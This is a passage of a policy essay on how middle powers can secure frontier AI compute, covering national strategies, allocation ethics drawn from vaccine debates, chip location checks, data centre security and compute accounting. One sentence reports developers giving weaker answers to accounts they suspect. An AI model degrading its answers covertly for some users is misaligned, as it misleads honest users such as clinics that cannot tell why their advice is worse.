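Joint projects are still mostly proposals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that several together could preserve some choice. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build frontier models. For the G7 countries other than the United States, that would be roughly 0.6% of economic output each year, and their treasuries would have to agree to spend it.

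By late October, some governments wanted national models, others favoured pooling resources, and others were looking for a position in the supply chain that would give them leverage, according to a paper published that month by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They add that many governments "have yet to make serious moves of any kind". The Netherlands already has leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but ASML built that position over decades for commercial reasons.

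The November rule on rented chips brought quicker and more compliant responses. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that Malaysia planned to warn its data centres about companies on American blacklists. Both responses began within days of the rule, so their link to American policy is much clearer than that of any European data centre.

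### Four futures for middle powers

Carnegie's paper argues that a country's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. These two variables give four scenarios, and the table matches each to a suitable strategy. The last strategy is Carnegie's, and the others follow from the two variables.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Suitable strategy |
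|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Get cheap models into ordinary businesses and public services |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Do the same, but quickly enough to keep up with competitors |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate reliable access, with more than one supplier if possible |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs, so that it hesitates to cut the country off |

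In Chokepoint World, developers learn to stop distillation and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so Chinese models fall further behind. The events of late 2026 look like steps in that direction. But frontier models can have a small advantage over open models for most everyday work and a large one for cyber defence, so a health ministry and an intelligence agency in the same country might need different strategies.

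Winter-Levy and his co-authors think leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario. But it takes a long time to acquire. Their example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. A government that wants protection from a cut-off next year will need another source of it, most likely open-weight models and chips at home.

### How good is self-supply?

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average since January 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was about seven months in a test of spatial reasoning that used photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

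Britain's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend in cyber skills. Open models trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026, NDTV reported. Whether open models are becoming a better alternative therefore depends on what a country wants to use them for.

Because the strongest open-weight models come from China, restrictions on Chinese developers also affect countries the US does not want to restrict. If a Kenyan hospital uses Moonshot's latest model, and restrictions slow Moonshot's releases from every six months to every year, the average age of the hospital's model rises from three months to six. The hospital is then three months further behind on average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at launch as before. It could switch to another developer's model between releases, but the same restrictions may have slowed that developer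 too.

A country that relies on open models still needs chips, and how many depends on their purpose. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht describes four thresholds at which domestic compute becomes useful:

- **Specialised inference:** enough to run services that are too sensitive, too important or too dependent on a fast response to send abroad.
- **Inference sovereignty:** enough to run all the AI the country uses.
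- **Narrow training:** enough to train specialised models, for example on confidential military or industrial data.
- **Frontier training:** enough to compete with the leading developers, which also takes top researchers.

A country could go further and export computing power, as oil states export oil. Leicht thought this would take about 5% of world supply, and that almost no country except the UAE was on course to reach that share.

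Most national plans in 2025 aimed for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s. Leicht complained that they fitted none of the thresholds, because governments had not estimated how much AI they would use, planned any ambitious training or paid much attention to security. His objection is less serious for the first threshold than for the others, because even a cluster of 5,000 GB200s could produce far more tokens than a country's emergency services are likely to need. A government with 100,000 chips therefore has enough hardware for its most important services, but it still has to secure the buildings and decide which services come first.

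Running those chips at home doesn't have to cost much more than renting them abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in computing power among 85 countries. Hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries.

If the cheapest foreign supplier charges $2.00 per chip-hour and production at home costs 20% more, a ministry that uses 2,000 chips all year would pay about $42 million at home instead of $35 million abroad. The extra $7 million could be a reasonable price for protection against a cut-off. If local operators' financing costs are ten percentage points higher than a large American cloud company's, that would add $0.29 per chip-hour by Lokshin's figures, or another $5 million a year. This protection costs poor countries the most because they usually face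 the highest financing costs.

The same narrow range of costs makes it hard for a country with cheap power to become an exporter. Lokshin adds two costs to each cross-border sale, one for network delays and a "sovereignty premium" for buyers who do not trust the supplier's laws or government. If a German bank would use a foreign data centre only at a 25% discount, a supplier whose costs are 20% lower cannot win its business. In the model, distrust among rich buyers removes nearly all of the developing countries' potential exports.

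That result depends on the size of the premium, which is much harder to observe than the price of electricity. Investment patterns are consistent with the result, though. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil have average costs and attract far more foreign investment. They are also larger and better connected, so trust may explain only part of the difference.

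Self-supply still leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers. If 90% of the cost is hardware, most of the money still goes to foreign chip companies, and the country must buy replacements from them every few years. Chips already in the country keep services running through a sudden cut-off if it also has a model to run on them, but they offer much less protection against an export ban that lasts for years.

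### Racing, hedging or acceptance

China is the clearest case of an excluded country racing to develop frontier AI, but it is weak evidence that exclusion causes racing. The United States restricted China because it was already a technological and military rival, and such a country would probably have wanted frontier AI anyway. Belarus, Eritrea and Myanmar are also in the American embargo group, and none of them has come near the frontier. A country needs money, engineers and a strong motive before exclusion can make it race. The controls did change how Chinese companies competed, pushing them towards rented chips, smaller models and distillation.

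Allies have mostly hedged by funding national capacity while remaining customers of American companies. They were already doing this before June, when most of them had good access, so a low tier can't be the main reason. The order probably strengthened the case for hedging, but its effect is hard to measure because it cut off every foreign country at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could check whether the fifteen countries whose institutions had just gained access to Mythos, and so had more to lose, now spend more on alternatives than similar countries that never had it.

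Acceptance is most common where a country earns money from American technology and has no close substitute for it, as in Malaysia and the UAE. The UAE had more bargaining power and traded investment and security promises for a large supply of chips, while Malaysia had to adjust to a rule that Washington had already written.

The November rule may eventually provide better evidence of whether a lower tier causes countries to hedge. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand but not to the Philippines, which has an economy of similar size and is also an American treaty ally. If Thailand starts buying Huawei's chips or paying for its own models while the Philippines does not, that would be stronger evidence of such an effect than anything European governments have done since June.

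## What would make an allocation legitimate?

Faced with the new American licence requirement, a Thai minister could object that Washington has no right to decide which chips Thailand gets, or that Thailand deserves more of them. These objections need separate answers, because a body with the right to decide can still divide capacity unfairly.

### Who may decide

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) proposed a standard for bodies such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. Countries then have a reason to follow a ruling even when they think it is mistaken. The standard is deliberately less demanding than justice, because countries disagree about what justice requires, and a body that had to satisfy them all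 would never win enough support to work.

Buchanan and Keohane reject several simpler tests. If every state had to consent, dictatorships would have a veto. The consent of democracies is not enough either, because a weak democracy can hardly afford to stay outside the world trading system, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. A world democracy is not a realistic prospect. Their own standard has three parts:

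- Democratic states consent to the institution and go on consenting.
- The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that countries could not otherwise get, and does what it says it does.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to check all this, and can change its goals and rules in response to criticism.

An institution that falls short on one criterion can still be legitimate, but its claim is weaker. Refusing to share information counts against an institution because it probably has something to hide.

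The standard was meant for bodies that states create, so applying it to a company or a single government goes beyond its original purpose, though Keohane later adapted it to situations without strong government or genuine democratic publics. The table gives a rough assessment of four possible deciders.

| Who decides | Consent of democratic states | Benefits others could not provide | Openness to outsiders |
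|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Only through contracts and the law | High, since it makes the model | Low, since its compute plans are trade secrets |
| A supplying government | From its own voters only | It can order companies to share, or to stop | Anything from published caps to unexplained orders |
| An allied board | From its members | High, if members commit chips | Good for members, poor for everyone else |
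| A universal body | The widest | Low, unless it controls some capacity | Potentially the best |

A company does not rule its customers if they can easily go elsewhere, but it comes closer to ruling when foreign hospitals depend on its model and have no good substitute. Even then, it does not owe poor countries free capacity merely because it has capacity. Buchanan and Keohane call inferring a duty in this way "duty dumping", and warn that it distracts from working out how to share the burden fairly.

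A supplying government answers to voters who gain from keeping chips at home, but it can still do better or worse by the standard. The AI Diffusion Rule at least let every country see its cap, while the June 2026 order included no details of the danger it was meant to prevent.

An allied board has a good claim to bind its own members but little claim to bind anyone else. It also risks being accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long been closely accountable to its biggest donors but not to the people its decisions affect most. A universal body avoids this problem only if its voting rules prevent it, and in the IMF one country can block major changes alone. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that an institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even without democracy or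 a fair founding agreement. A board that reliably delivered capacity to poor countries could therefore earn some authority that it lacked at the start.

### One thousand units, three countries

Suppose a legitimate body has 1,000 units of frontier capacity to divide among three invented countries. Asteria is rich and hosts most of the data centres, Borvia is middle-income and makes some of the equipment, and Calda is poor.

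| | Asteria | Borvia | Calda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| People without adequate health care | 5 million | 20 million | 75 million |
| Contribution to supply | 80% | 20% | none |
| Units it could put to use this year | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

The next table shows what each country would get under six rules. Under the last two, Asteria serves its own people first, and the other countries divide the rest by need. Asteria wants 900 units, including 240 for essential services.

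| Rule | Asteria | Borvia | Calda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Need, measured by lack of health care | 50 | 200 | 750 |
| Contribution to supply | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Ability to use the capacity | 500 | 375 | 125 |
| Asteria first, without limit | 900 | 21 | 79 |
| Asteria first, for essential services only | 240 | 160 | 600 |

Depending on the principle chosen, Calda's share ranges from 0% to 75% of the total, and Asteria's from 5% to 90%. This choice matters far more than technical improvements to a formula.

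Rules can also be combined. The need rule would give Calda 750 units, but Calda can use only 250. If the body passed the other 500 to Asteria and Borvia by need, Asteria would end up with 150 units and Borvia with 600, so Borvia would get the most even though Calda's people need it more.

### Equal shares or greatest need

Philosophers debated most of these rules in 2020 and 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) objected to the plan to give countries doses in proportion to population. They argued that equal concern for people means responding to their different situations. For example, nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population, regardless of how many people in each country had HIV.

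Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, sends each vaccine dose where it would prevent the most harm. Its first phase aims to prevent early deaths, the second also aims to reduce poverty and lost national income, and the third aims to stop the virus spreading. Preventing death comes first because death is irreversible and nobody can compensate the victim.

The first phase measures harm in years of life lost, using one life table for the whole world. A death at 30 therefore counts the same in a country where people usually die at 60 as in one where they live to 85. Suppose a batch of vaccine could prevent four deaths at age 30 in one country or twelve at age 80 in another, and the table gives a 30-year-old 58 more years and an 80-year-old 10. The batch would save 232 years of life in the first country and 120 in the second, so the first would get it.

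Harris (2020), in *Combatting Covid-19*, would object that this lets twelve people die to save four. He argues that everyone who wants to go on living loses the same thing by dying, the rest of their life, and that valuing each year of life equally does not show equal concern for people. He also objects that the model gives little guidance on dividing vaccine between countries. This second objection is weaker, because the model ranks countries by the years of life each dose would save there.

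Some evidence also supports equal shares. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact*, a modelling study, found that dividing 2 billion vaccine doses among countries in proportion to population would be both efficient and equitable. One likely reason is that every country has some people at high risk, and the first doses do the most good when given to those people.

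*Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* shows that any division by country can treat similar people differently. If two equally populous countries get 100 doses each, and one has 50 old people while the other has 200, the first can vaccinate all its old people and 50 younger ones, but the second must leave 100 old people waiting. Similarly, equal national shares of AI could leave one country's hospitals short of capacity while another country uses its share to write advertisements.

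### How much a country may keep

*Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines* (Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues, 2021) holds that fairness concerns people, not countries. Most people do not choose where they live, so on this view rich countries must not give their own residents any priority.

Ferguson and Caplan (2020) reply in *Love thy neighbour?* that people have special obligations to their own communities, and that leaders have promised to protect their citizens. They think all lives are equally valuable, but that a government can have a further reason to save some. Ties between states may also matter, so a country could have reason to favour an ally or a people it once colonised. Fredette (2025) goes further in *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice*, arguing that rich countries owe poorer ones priority as compensation for economic and ecological harm.

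Ferguson and Caplan do not say how much a government may keep. Emanuel and colleagues first set the limit at herd immunity, the point where each infected person infects fewer than one other, since further doses would then do much more good abroad. By 2021, new variants had emerged, and a country might have to vaccinate about 90% of its people to reach that point. Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues then proposed in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) that a government could instead keep vaccine until deaths fell to the level of a bad flu season, provided it also took reasonable precautions such as masks and ventilation. This limit reflects a risk that the country already accepts for itself. The United States government, for example, did not close schools or borders during the 2017–18 flu season, which killed about 165 people a day.

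A supplying country could keep enough AI capacity to run its essential services as well as they ran before the shortage, then share the rest. Under this rule, Asteria could keep 240 units but not 900. The limit would have to be defined by results, such as hours of lost electricity or hospital waiting times, rather than by a fixed number of tokens, because a power company that was safe last year may need a better model once attackers have one.

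In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Four, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021), Emanuel says he thinks a government has a stronger case for keeping first doses than for keeping boosters. Similarly, Asteria has a stronger case for keeping its first 240 units than for keeping the next 660.

A government that puts its own people first must also decide who they are. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021), the philosopher Cécile Fabre suggests that the most plausible case for national priority rests on living together under one state's authority rather than on nationality. A home-first rule on this basis would include foreign residents, whom the June order excluded.

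### Does building the supply earn a larger share?

Asteria could argue that it deserves 800 units because it paid for the data centres. Emanuel and colleagues consider the same argument about vaccines. They reply that countries that financed the research already earn the profits and get their permitted share first. They add that research depends on many countries, including Chile, which supplies a tree extract used in several of the vaccines. Their main objection is that contributing takes wealth, and hospitals do not allocate livers to the patients who donate most to research on liver disease.

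Much of this applies to AI, which depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and engineers from all over the world. But unlike the number of livers, the number of chips depends on what investors expect to earn. If Asteria's companies had to give most of their capacity away, they would build less. The body could reduce this problem by paying them for the capacity, which would reward contribution without giving Asteria's residents priority over Calda's.

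A need rule can also discourage countries from reducing their own need. Some critics of the Fair Priority Model said it penalised countries that had controlled the virus well. Emanuel and colleagues answered that allocation should be forward-looking, because residents often had little say in what their governments did. That argument is persuasive in a sudden pandemic, but over several years, a government that expects a larger share if it doesn't build data centres has less reason to build them. The oil-sharing formula avoided this problem by counting the reserves that members were required to hold rather than those they held.

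### What "need" means for a technology with many uses

A vaccine protects against one disease, so experts can estimate how many deaths a dose would prevent, but AI can read scans, defend power grids, check tax returns and make films. A country might need AI because it has few doctors, because its hospitals are under attack, or because its companies are losing customers to foreign rivals with better models.

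The body could use the Fair Priority Model's order of urgency, first serving uses that prevent deaths and other irreversible harm, then those that reduce poverty, and only then ordinary business. A country's share would then be the sum of its urgent uses.

The second phase would be much harder to apply to AI. It measures economic benefit partly by the absolute gain in national income. If AI raised output by 0.5% in a $20 trillion economy, the gain would be $100 billion, while a 10% rise in a $20 billion economy would add only $2 billion. If income were the only measure, nearly all the capacity would go to the rich country. The model also counts reductions in poverty, which could reverse the result, but whoever runs it has to choose the weights.

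Governments might also exaggerate their needs. Emanuel and colleagues thought this unlikely for COVID-19, because a country that overstated its outbreak would scare off visitors and investors. A ministry that overstated how many tokens its clinics need would not scare them off, so the body would need to check requests against actual use.

A country's need for capacity also overlaps with its ability to use it. Experts surveyed for *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* treated the ability to distribute vaccine and provide care as one of the most important parts of need. Herlitz and colleagues object to giving people less because their country has poor infrastructure. Emanuel and colleagues accept that sending doses nobody can administer is wasteful, but say that fairness may also require helping the country build what it lacks. Grigorian sees better governance as an affordable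 way for developing countries to put AI to productive use. Calda might at first benefit more from some money for networks and training than from a larger share of capacity.

Even equal shares are hard to define. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing AI use, points out that the same sentence takes different numbers of tokens in different languages. If Calda's language takes twice as many as Asteria's, a million tokens will give Calda's people half as much text. The paper also distinguishes inequality in the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents. A country with plenty of tokens from a weak model could still be badly off.

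### When a government would misuse its share

Emanuel and colleagues would deliver vaccine to governments first, but they think the moral claim to it belongs to individuals. They would therefore supply authoritarian countries as long as the doses reached ordinary people. Withholding vaccine in that case would mostly punish people for having a bad government. If a ruling elite hoarded the doses, the next delivery could depend on fairer distribution.

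Unlike vaccine doses, AI capacity can be turned by a government against the people it was meant for. A ministry could, for example, use a model to search protesters' messages. A body that knowingly supplied such a ministry would be helping to violate basic rights, and so would itself fail Buchanan and Keohane's minimum moral requirement.

The allocating body would not have to cut off a whole country to keep AI capacity from a government that might misuse it. The supplier can run the model on its own machines and give accounts to clinics and schools but not to the interior ministry. The government could still block the service or demand the clinics' records. COVAX's attempt to reach people whom governments might neglect completed only two deliveries, so the body should not assume that bypassing a government will be easy. If no safe route exists, the body could hold the country's share in reserve,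 which would preserve the residents' claim without giving their government capacity it could misuse.

### Why would a supplier accept any limit?

A realist would call this debate irrelevant, because a country with the chips will keep what it wants. Rich countries kept the vaccines they wanted in 2021, and so did India, whose export ban Emanuel considers no more excusable than theirs. Irwin and colleagues list a possible veto by AI superpowers as an objection to the tax they propose. Lie and Miller's *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) concludes that any workable scheme has to start from each state's responsibility for its own population.

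Buchanan and Keohane reply that support based on moral reasons may last longer than support based on self-interest or fear, since interests change and threats are not always credible. Rules that seem unfair are probably also harder to enforce. Suppose a country would gain 10 by secretly reselling its chips and lose 40 if inspectors found out. The inspectors would have to catch at least 25% of such sales to deter it. If the country thought the rule against reselling was fair and counted breaking it as a loss of 4 in itself, catching 15% would be enough.

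This is an argument rather than a measured effect. Governments mostly kept to the voluntary metal shares of the early 1950s, but they also had a selfish reason to avoid a bidding war. A determined rival might smuggle chips even if the rules were fair. The argument is strongest for allies and middle-tier countries, whose cooperation a supplier needs and whose companies it cannot watch all the time.

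The realist is probably right that Asteria would never accept 50 units. It might accept a limit that protected its essential services and some of its ordinary demand, especially if it needed Borvia's equipment. Fair procedures should be even easier for it to accept, because they use very little of its capacity.

### Minimum procedures

The first requirement is to publish the criteria before a shortage begins, including the data behind them and the level at which rationing starts, so that a ministry should be able to work out its own share. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure of domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers responses before adopting it.

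Users need notice of individual cuts too. A hospital could move its work to another model in a few weeks but not overnight. In an emergency the supplier may have to make the cut without notice, but it could then explain why within a fixed number of days.

A supplier that refuses a country's request should explain whether the reason is scarcity or security, because a country refused as a security risk needs to know what would make it acceptable. If the evidence of that risk is secret, the supplier could show it to independent reviewers with security clearance.

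Those reviewers, or whoever else hears an appeal, should not be the people who made the decision. They also have to work quickly. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so a month-long appeal would have ended after access had returned. The supplier could keep essential services running until the ruling in a dispute over scarcity, but it could not safely do that if the dispute were about a dangerous user.

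The body should review the whole scheme at least once a year. Countries and independent groups outside the body should be able to challenge its formula and its choice of whom to answer to. Negotiators who bargain in public tend to take tougher positions and risk a breakdown, so the body could publish its rules, figures and reasons but keep the bargaining private.

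## Can capacity be shared without spreading dangerous uses?

A supplier might accept that another country has a fair claim to frontier AI capacity but still refuse to provide it, for fear that the recipient will misuse it or pass it on. The risk depends on whether the supplier sells chips, runs a data centre in the other country, or lets people there use a model over the internet.

### What the supplier can still control

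| | Chips sold abroad | Data centre abroad, run by the supplier | Remote use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Smugglers can move the chips | Spies could take chips, or the parameters of any model kept there | The parameters stay on machines the supplier chose |
| Misuse and military use | The owner decides, and the supplier sees little | The supplier chooses its tenants and sees how much they use | The developer can monitor requests and refuse them |
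| Resale | Of the chips | Of rented chip time | Of accounts |
| Distillation | The owner can train a copy on the chips | A tenant can do the same | Every answer could help train a copy |
| Withdrawing access later | Only new chips and support | The service, unless the host takes over the site | Everything, within hours |

The last row matters most when a recipient turns hostile. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia maintains that its chips contain no "kill switches". A buyer that loses Washington's trust therefore keeps its working chips. This gives suppliers a reason to prefer remote access, and recipients that fear a cut-off a reason to prefer chips.

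### Finding out where chips are

A government that limits chips by country needs to know whether they stay where it allowed them to go. Satellite positioning is no help, because the signals do not get through data centre walls. Another method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. Modern Nvidia chips hold a secret key that proves which chip is answering. A trusted server at a known location sends a message and waits for the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds,

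distance to the chip in kilometres ≤ 150 × *t*

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network delays could also explain it.

The method is cheap. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 servers, which comes to at most $12.5 million a year for the servers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a basic version has worked on H100s, but they concede that a capable adversary could defeat it and that it provides no information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

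On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which confirms the identity and location of chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). The tool uses reply times and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). 100,000 chips is equivalent to about 3% of the GB200s and GB300s that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. It is too early to know how many diverted chips the tool finds.

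Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, one of the three export measures lawmakers have agreed to put in the defence bill, would require them for advanced chips sold abroad. In March the chip industry's trade association called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the checks were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, though its November announcement makes the trade association's objection harder to defend.

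The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or locks that disable a chip outside a permitted area. The bill would help officials discover that a chip had moved, but they would still have to recover it or punish the seller. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location, which could help Huawei.

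### Inspectors, customers and uses

Inspectors can also visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. They need not check every chip. If a fraction *f* of a buyer's chips has gone missing and inspectors pick *k* at random from a large stock,

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the chips are missing, checking 60 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding that some are gone. If only 1% are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two, so that inspectors don't have to travel.

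Avellar and Grunewald rated ten checks that officials or companies could put in place within about a year. The table gives eight of them.

| Check | What it tests | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | Location | Established | High |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | Novel | High |
| Asking for random chips back | Location | Novel | High |
| Inspection by video | Location | Relatively established | Medium |
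| Tracing export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low |
| Stricter identification of customers | Buyer | Established | Medium |
| Auditing how much capacity cloud companies give each customer | Use | Novel | Medium |
| Comparing a buyer's declared use with its business | Use | Relatively established | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured detection rates. Even inspection, the most established check, can fail. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors about equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald now recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work in addition to reading their labels.

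None of the checks on use has a high rating. An inspector can confirm that a university still has its 2,000 chips without learning whether it uses them for climate models or missile designs. Customer checks have a similar gap because they screen a buyer before the sale and cannot track what happens afterward.

The Bureau also has too few staff and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not close the gap. They want private auditors to do much of the work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

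### Data centres as targets

A supplier that runs the data centre itself knows where its chips are and who rents them, but the site is still exposed to its neighbours, the host government and possibly enemies. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. The strikes also cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

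Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) uses the March strikes to introduce four dangers:

- Spies or insiders could steal a model's parameters, sabotage the site or secretly alter the AI systems running there.
- The host government could use its own laws to demand data or changes in how the site operates. Even close allies have laws that conflict with American interests.
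- If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, their hosts could use this as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive.
- Enemies could destroy the site. Reinforced buildings and air defences are costly and might not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones, and no agreement with the host can guarantee the site's safety.

Brookings plans to spend nine months studying which kinds of AI work belong in which countries and under what conditions, so its paper describes the dangers without estimating how likely they are. The paper does not conclude that frontier data centres should stay in the United States. Google's charitable arm is funding the project.

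Brookings considers the risks greatest at sites that develop frontier models. A site that only answers requests is less exposed, and placing it near its users gets them answers sooner. If it runs open-weight models, thieves would gain nothing from copying the weights. A site that runs the newest closed model needs much stronger protection, since one theft could end the developer's control over that model everywhere.

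Security standards could reduce the risk of theft. Lawfare suggests minimum rules on who may enter a building and how operators screen staff and vet hardware. American regulators have no jurisdiction over most foreign sites, but Washington could make such rules a condition of a chip licence. Leicht advises countries seeking frontier models to improve their data centre security before anyone requires it, because many of these countries have not started.

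Keeping all the capacity in the United States is not safe either. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), American data centres are not officially designated as critical infrastructure, a status that would bring federal help with security. If most of the world's capacity is in one country, a large power failure or attack there could interrupt services everywhere.

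### Watching how people use a model

With remote access, the developer can check who a customer is, look for suspicious patterns in requests and close an account. The best evidence on how well this works comes from distillation. Anthropic's monitoring traced the copying it attributes to Chinese companies, but only after Claude had given millions of answers. The stricter safeguards that followed in September seem to have worked better, since they helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model.

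Stricter monitoring also affects honest users. Chinese researchers say some developers now give weaker answers to accounts they suspect. A clinic wrongly suspected by such a developer may get worse advice without knowing why. Leicht expects developers to demand more proof of identity and to give more weight to geopolitics when choosing customers. Large companies can handle the paperwork, but start-ups and poorer governments may have to use the model through an approved vendor's product, with fewer functions.

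Military use is especially hard to recognise from requests, because an army and a shipping company both plan routes and repair lorries. A contract can ban military work, but the developer may have to rely on the customer's identity to enforce the ban. This is another reason to give accounts to named hospitals and utilities rather than a block of tokens to a whole government.

### The danger of sharing too little

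Refusing access also creates security risks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few partners early access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Leicht noted that the publicly named partners were American corporations.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at cyber tasks. If so, attackers using open-weight models would have gained abilities like those of Mythos, announced in April, between August and November. Partners in fifteen countries gained access about two months after the announcement, which gave them roughly two to five months to make repairs first. A ministry elsewhere would get a comparable model only when its attackers did. Open-weight models may have taken longer to match Mythos on the hardest attacks, at which Kimi K3 did poorly.

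Early access for a few American companies can still protect people abroad. If a company repairs software that the whole world uses, a hospital in Nairobi benefits as soon as it installs the update. But nobody in that group has reason to examine a program that only the Kenyan tax office uses. An AI developer could scan such software itself and send back the repairs without giving the tax office an account, but the office would have to show its code to a foreign company.

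Leicht also suspects that governments will pursue goals besides defence. An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw may want to exploit it before others can fix it. He expects Washington to use access to models as leverage in unrelated disputes, as it has used intelligence in trade negotiations. Concentrating frontier capacity in the United States would therefore give its government influence over how well other countries can defend themselves, including against the United States.

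In cyber defence, wide access to a new model on its first day could help attackers, but a long delay leaves foreign defenders exposed once attackers have similar capabilities. This favours giving foreign hospitals, banks and power companies monitored access under their own names well before then, even if the general public has to wait. No study has yet compared break-ins in countries with and without early access, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

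### Could anyone verify an agreed share?

Suppose a supplier promises foreign hospitals a share of its inference capacity, then cuts that share and blames a shortage. The hospitals can count the tokens they receive, but they can't tell whether the shortage is real or the supplier has moved the chips to its own research. To find out, someone needs an account of how the supplier is using all its chips.

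Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such an account for AI companies. It would work in four steps:

1. The company records every job its chips perform, including the chip type, the hours used, the person or account responsible, and the model or data involved.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours of an H100, and classifies each job. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
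3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Converting chip hours into compute can greatly change the result. Suppose a company uses 1,000 chip hours on older chips to serve customers and 1,000 on newer chips for research. Customers get half the chip hours, but only a quarter of the compute if each newer chip does three times as much work per hour. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion rates.

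Classification is harder. Dean and Larsen define capability research as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. They also argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They think extra measures could keep the error at about 6%, though this is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result.

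If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might be using 21%. If the company promised 5% of its compute to foreign hospitals, that share would be smaller than the error. The hospitals' own token counts would be better evidence of delivery, and the company's compute records would mainly help show whether a claimed shortage was real. Each entry in those records already identifies the customer's account, so adding the customer's country would be a small change. Foreign governments might object to American auditors seeing how much their ministries use AI.

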